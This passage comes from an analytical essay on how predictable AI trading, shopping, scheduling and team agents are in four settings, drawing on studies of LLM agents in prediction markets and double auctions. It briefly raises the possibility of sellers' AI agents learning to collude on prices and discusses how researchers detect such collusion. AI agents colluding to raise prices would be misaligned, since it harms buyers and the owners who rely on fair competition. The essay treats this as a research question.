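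An agent may therefore have reason to be predictable in some choices and unpredictable in others, even within a single negotiation. Its owner can publish its rules for payment and delivery, keep its price limit in private instructions that outsiders with a copy of the agent would not have, and use a random-number generator to choose its passwords.

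## Four settings where AI agents meet

Two agents that run on the same model can face very different pressure to be unpredictable, depending on what their owners use them for. An agent that trades shares faces opponents who profit from predicting its behavior, but probably nobody would try to predict the behavior of one that books rooms for its owner's staff.

### Exchanges and prediction markets

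Financial exchanges come closest to meeting all four conditions. A correct forecast earns money, software can act on it within seconds, thousands of parties look for patterns, and a trader who sells too cheaply loses what the buyer gains. In a prediction market, gains and losses cancel exactly before fees.

Election markets suggest that forecasts are worse when one condition is weaker and traders have less to gain from acting on a good forecast. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares forecasts of the 2024 US elections by their Brier scores. The score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, so lower is better. In the presidential race, four markets without a low limit on bets scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract and so reduces the reward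 for a good forecast, scored 0.219. Three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. All these scores depend on a single result, though, so any forecaster who gave Donald Trump a higher chance of winning scored better.

The House races were less attractive to traders. The exchange Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the vote, and they drew less than $250,000 in total. A model from the polling site FiveThirtyEight predicted these races better than the market did (0.192 against 0.241), and trading on it would have made money. Few traders had a reason to look for the market's error because there was so little to win.

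Software already does much of the trading on prediction markets. A Bloomberg analysis, reported in BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, identified 5 percent of accounts on Polymarket, the largest prediction market, as bots. Those accounts made 75 percent of the trades by value. On Kalshi in 2024, traders who each made more than 5,000 trades in 33 days, or about 150 a day, accounted for 79 percent of the volume. Neither figure measures how many of these traders use language models, and many bots may follow simple coded rules.

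The bots seem to profit from getting better prices rather than from forecasting events. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises research in which automated traders picked the right side 49.9 percent of the time, yet earned $133 million in total because they got better prices. If a contract turns out to be worth $1, a trader who paid 50 cents for it makes 50 cents, while one who paid 85 cents makes 15. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, find that successful traders on Polymarket post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept whatever price is available. So the bots may know no more than anyone else about who will win an election, but they can count on impatient traders to accept a poor price.

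Language models have done worse. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost between 16 and 31 percent. On Polymarket, where the models started four weeks later and could search for their own markets, the average loss was 1.1 percent. Each model had one account on each exchange, so luck may explain some of the difference, and newer models may do better. But if bad choices, and not only trading costs, caused the losses on Kalshi, other traders could have profited by betting against the models.

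Agents that trade stocks can also be easy to predict. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), agents bought the companies with the best news, but their picks did no better than random stocks from the same sector. A company's news score strongly predicted whether the agents would buy its stock, but not the stock's future return. The agents chose the right kind of news but acted on it too late. A faster trader who scored the same headlines could buy first and sell to them, if there were enough of these agents to move the price.

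This is easier still when an agent trades from a public cryptocurrency wallet, where everyone can see its past orders. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) points out that rivals can anticipate such an agent's trades and trade ahead of them. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, argues that fast AI trading may make prices less predictable, and expects forecasting the behavior of competing AI systems to become a large part of investment analysis. Simonian offers no data for this, but the same split between less predictable prices and predictable traders appears with the index funds, whose orders are easy to forecast.

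### A market made up entirely of language models

Most of these agents trade alongside people and conventional software, which can correct the agents' mistakes. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without those people and that software by repeating an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith ran with people in 1962.

The market is a double auction, the system that most large exchanges use. Buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when the two meet. Each of 11 buyers has a maximum price, and each of 11 sellers has a minimum. Both sets of limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At a price of $2.00, six buyers and six sellers can trade, and their combined gain is $7.50, the maximum possible. Nobody knows anyone else's limit, but people in such experiments usually find the right price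 after a few rounds.

Struski and colleagues filled all 22 roles with copies of one model and ran five rounds. They repeated this ten times for each of three models. The table gives the scatter of prices (their standard deviation around $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00) and the share of the $7.50 that the traders obtained.

| Traders | Price scatter, round 1 | Price scatter, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
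|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily, as people did. GPT-5.4 did worst in the fourth round, when its copies obtained 36 percent of the possible gains, or $2.70. They raised their bids or lowered their asking prices one cent at a time and rarely traded until bids and asking prices were almost equal. Each round stopped after 300 turns, often before prices got that close. A longer round might have produced more trades, but a market that needs more time is less useful. The smallest model came closest to the human result, though Struski and colleagues warn that they didn't design the experiment to compare model sizes.

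A scatter of 28 percent means that prices of $1.44 and $2.56 were not unusual in the Gemini markets. A dealer who bought at the lower price and sold at the higher one would have made $1.12 and narrowed the gap. The rules ruled out dealers, since each agent could trade only once a round and only on its own side. So the agents had opposed interests and a reason to forecast each other, but none could act on a forecast that prices would stay scattered. Prices in Smith's markets converged without dealers, which suggests that markets of language models may depend more on them.

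The result also makes collusion harder to identify. Some researchers treat high prices and one-cent price cuts as signs of collusion. Struski and colleagues object that this assumes honest agents would reach the competitive price, which their own honest agents didn't.

### How quickly a profitable signal fades

Published tests don't clearly show whether agents can find profitable patterns at all. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 trading systems built on language models. Only 47 of the studies reported trading costs, so in the other 33 a pattern too small to cover those costs could look profitable. Fifty kept the test period separate from earlier data. Without that separation, a model may have already seen the prices it is supposed to forecast. Forty-eight guarded against survivorship bias, which arises when researchers test only on companies that are still in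 business.

If agents do find patterns, they may also use them up faster. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model how long a newly discovered pattern takes to lose half of its extra return:

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the monthly rate at which the pattern fades without AI traders, and δ is what AI traders add. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012, which gives a half-life of 58 months. If 70 percent of institutions use AI and their systems make fairly similar errors, Meng and Chen calculate a half-life of 18 months. That implies a δ of about 0.0265, so AI traders would cause more than two-thirds of the decay.

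Meng and Chen's formula implies that each new adopter shortens a pattern's life by less than the last one did, although they write the opposite. If δ grows in proportion to adoption, going from zero to 10 percent of institutions using AI cuts the half-life from 58 months to 44, while going from 70 to 80 percent cuts it only from 18 to about 16.

A stranger problem is that δ is proportional to the similarity of the AI systems' errors. AI traders with unrelated errors would then add nothing to the decay, even though they would all be buying the same underpriced shares. The size of the effect is also a guess, though its direction is plausible. The figure of 18 months comes from a model that Meng and Chen calibrated to real data, including the declines that McLean and Pontiff found after publication, but tested on simulated portfolios and returns.

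On exchanges, the condition most in doubt is having many independent competitors. There would be very few if most traders were as alike as the copies in the quiz market that Begin and colleagues studied. Private data and different models would raise the number, and for now the many traders who aren't language models raise it too.

### Shopping and bargaining

When an agent shops for its owner, money is at stake and the seller gains by predicting what the agent will do. But buyer and seller both lose if the deal falls through, so their interests conflict only over the price. The hotel and the chair seller, for example, both want the sale of 100 chairs to go through at some price between the lowest she would accept and the highest the hotel would pay.

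The double-auction experiment also recorded how agents make concessions. In the GPT-5.4 markets, whichever side made the first offer chose its price fairly freely. When an agent on the other side then made its own first offer, it almost always offered its limit price. A buyer that could pay up to $2.75 would bid $2.75, although it could have started at $1.50 and raised its bid later. The only exception was a run in which an agent accepted the opening offer immediately.

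This habit is expensive because a seller who knew about it could open with an absurdly high price, wait for the buyers to reveal their limits and accept the best bid. Struski and colleagues did not include such a seller in the market, and we can't tell from average prices whether anyone profited by accident. If sellers gained in the runs where they moved first and buyers gained in the others, the average would still be near $2.00.

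The evidence of a loss is better for the copies of GPT-5.4 mini. Sellers who lowered the best asking price did so by one cent in more than 90 percent of cases, while buyers who raised the best bid did so by more than 25 cents in nearly 40 percent of cases. The average price was above $2.00 in all five rounds, starting at $2.33 and ending at $2.13. Supply and demand were symmetric and every agent ran on the same model, so the sellers' advantage had to come from how the model behaves in each role. An owner who uses this model to buy something may overpay.

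Competition among sellers could remove that cost without changing the habit. A seller who alone knows that the hotel's agent accepts anything up to $240 will quote $235. But if five sellers know it and the agent takes the cheapest quote, each gains by slightly undercutting the others, and the price falls towards the usual $200 (unless the sellers' agents learn to collude). Anyone with a copy of the agent could still find out that it accepts $240, but no seller could get that price. If the agent instead takes the first quote below its limit, the sellers will compete to answer fastest, and the hotel will keep paying about $235.

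Much of a shopping agent's behaviour comes from its instructions. Sashihara, Fujita and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces*, simulated a market in which agents bought and sold datasets. The agents' purchases resembled those in a real data market more closely than purchases in older simulations did. But the prompt told sellers to do nothing unless special circumstances required action, and a fixed rule made buyers leave after planning more than seven times in a row. Anyone who read these rules could have forecast many of the agents' moves without running a model. New buyers also had a 50 percent chance of receiving a goal based on the best-selling datasets. This creates positive feedback, so a forecast that a dataset will be popular could help make it popular.

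The missing condition is therefore fully opposed interests. Standard contracts would create them by fixing quality, delivery and payment in advance, leaving only the price to negotiate. The losing side also has to notice its loss. A trader sees her losses every evening, but a hotel that has never seen another quote may not know it paid $35 too much for each chair. Owners who compared the prices their agents paid with those others paid would have a reason to change their agents' habits.

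### Shared capacity

When agents share computers, a network connection or a road, acting on a forecast tends to make it less accurate, as with the drivers who choose between the bridge and the tunnel. The missing condition is usually a gain large enough to justify forecasting. A driver who foresees a jam saves perhaps ten minutes and can use the forecast for only one car, while a trader with an equally good forecast can buy 10,000 shares.

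Suppose 1,500 agents each need one machine for an hour tonight. The data centre has 1,000 machines, and the jobs can run at midnight or at 1 a.m., so there is room for all of them. But most owners have left the start time at its default of midnight, and 1,200 jobs arrive then. Two hundred of them, picked at random, fail, and each costs its owner 30 cents to restart.

Anyone who has seen last night's log can forecast tonight's overload. An owner who moves her job to 1 a.m. avoids a one-in-six chance of losing 30 cents, which saves her only 5 cents on average, so she may not bother. The failures cost the owners a total of $60 a night, but no forecaster can collect that money, so the overload can continue for years.

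Tradable reservations would change this. Suppose the data centre sells 1,000 reservations for each hour and lets holders resell them. Midnight reservations cost 50 cents in the afternoon and 80 cents at 11 p.m., because many owners buy late. A firm that buys 500 in the afternoon and resells them makes $150 a night. Other firms copy it, and the afternoon price rises until the difference barely covers the cost of trading. Owners who don't mind waiting choose 1 a.m., which is now cheaper.

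After that, competition makes it hard to forecast whether a reservation will gain value during the evening, but the number of jobs at midnight is easier to forecast than before, because the reservations cap it at 1,000. Reservations that owners can't resell would also limit the number of jobs, but nobody would have a reason to forecast anything. A midnight surcharge would increase what an owner saves by moving her own job, but she still couldn't profit from forecasting the other 1,199 jobs.

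Navigation services are a partial exception, because they forecast traffic for many drivers at once and lose customers if they do it badly. But if one service guides most of the cars, there are no longer many independent competitors. The service then has to account for its own effect on traffic, like Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster, or it will send them all to the tunnel and create a jam there.

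Even a direct penalty may not spread agents out, because the larger models in the overload experiments kept crowding onto a resource even though they lost points for it.

### Teams with one owner

A company may run hundreds of agents that share a model and a goal, such as maintaining its software. None of the four conditions holds here in the usual sense. The agents aren't rewarded for forecasting each other, they don't compete, and one agent's error hurts them all. Being predictable helps them, because an agent that can tell which bug a teammate will fix can work on a different one.

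Fleets of trading agents give some idea of how regularly agents with common software can behave. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on two fleets that grew out of the same design. In one, 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrencies for 21 days. In the other, more than 500 agents, about 100 at a time, traded contracts on cryptocurrency prices from June to August 2026. Individual users funded or created the agents, so the fleets weren't teams and had no common goal.

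The agents' median leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it, was 5 in both calm and volatile markets. A careful trader would normally take smaller positions in a volatile market. The constant median makes the typical position easy to forecast, though individual agents may have varied their leverage. Users also adjusted their agents' attitude with sliders. One slider setting accounted for 11 percent of positions but 62 percent of liquidations, in which the exchange closes a position because the money behind it is running out. Someone who could see the sliders would have known where to expect most of the liquidations. But neither fleet was any good at forecasting whether prices would rise or fall.

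A team's joint result can be hard to forecast even if each member is predictable. Suppose a job passes through 20 agents, and a Predictor can foresee each agent's choice 95 percent of the time, given what that agent has received. The chance of foreseeing the whole sequence is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. This happens even without competition, because each agent builds on the work of the one before and small surprises add up. If the owner tests the final product and sends it back until it passes, the result may be predictable again, even though the steps leading to it are not.

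Copying a whole team also costs more than copying one agent. The chair seller paid 20 cents a run, but if a team uses $500 of computing on a job, each trial run costs another $500. The owner can forecast more cheaply from the records of earlier jobs, which outsiders normally can't see.

An owner could deliberately create the missing conditions. If agents had to bid against each other for computing time from their own budgets, each would gain by predicting its teammates' bids. An owner could also reward one agent for finding mistakes that the others make repeatedly. That would create opposed interests, but the mistakes would disappear only if the owner retrained the other agents or changed their instructions. Most owners would do this to make their agents more reliable, and wouldn't want it to make them harder to predict as well.

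### The settings compared

The last two rows of the table give verdicts for a Predictor that has public information when predicting outcomes and a copy of the model when predicting agents. For teams, the Predictor has the owner's records in both rows.

| | Exchanges and prediction markets | Shopping and bargaining | Shared capacity | Teams with one owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to prediction | Yes | Yes, for the other side | Small, unless users can trade reservations | No |
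| Cheap action on forecasts | Usually, within limits on money and positions | Yes, by adjusting a quote | Only for one's own use | Only if the owner allows it |
| Many independent competitors | Many traders, but copies of one model count as few | Often only a few sellers | Many users with similar habits | No |
| Opposed interests | Yes | Over the price only | Partly, when capacity runs short | No |
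| Outcome predictability | Low for price changes | High for whether a deal happens if the limits are far apart, lower for the price | High while habits last | High for routine work, lower for long chains of tasks |
| Agent predictability | Often high, unless the agent has private data or randomises | High, except for private limits | High where agents follow defaults | High for single steps |
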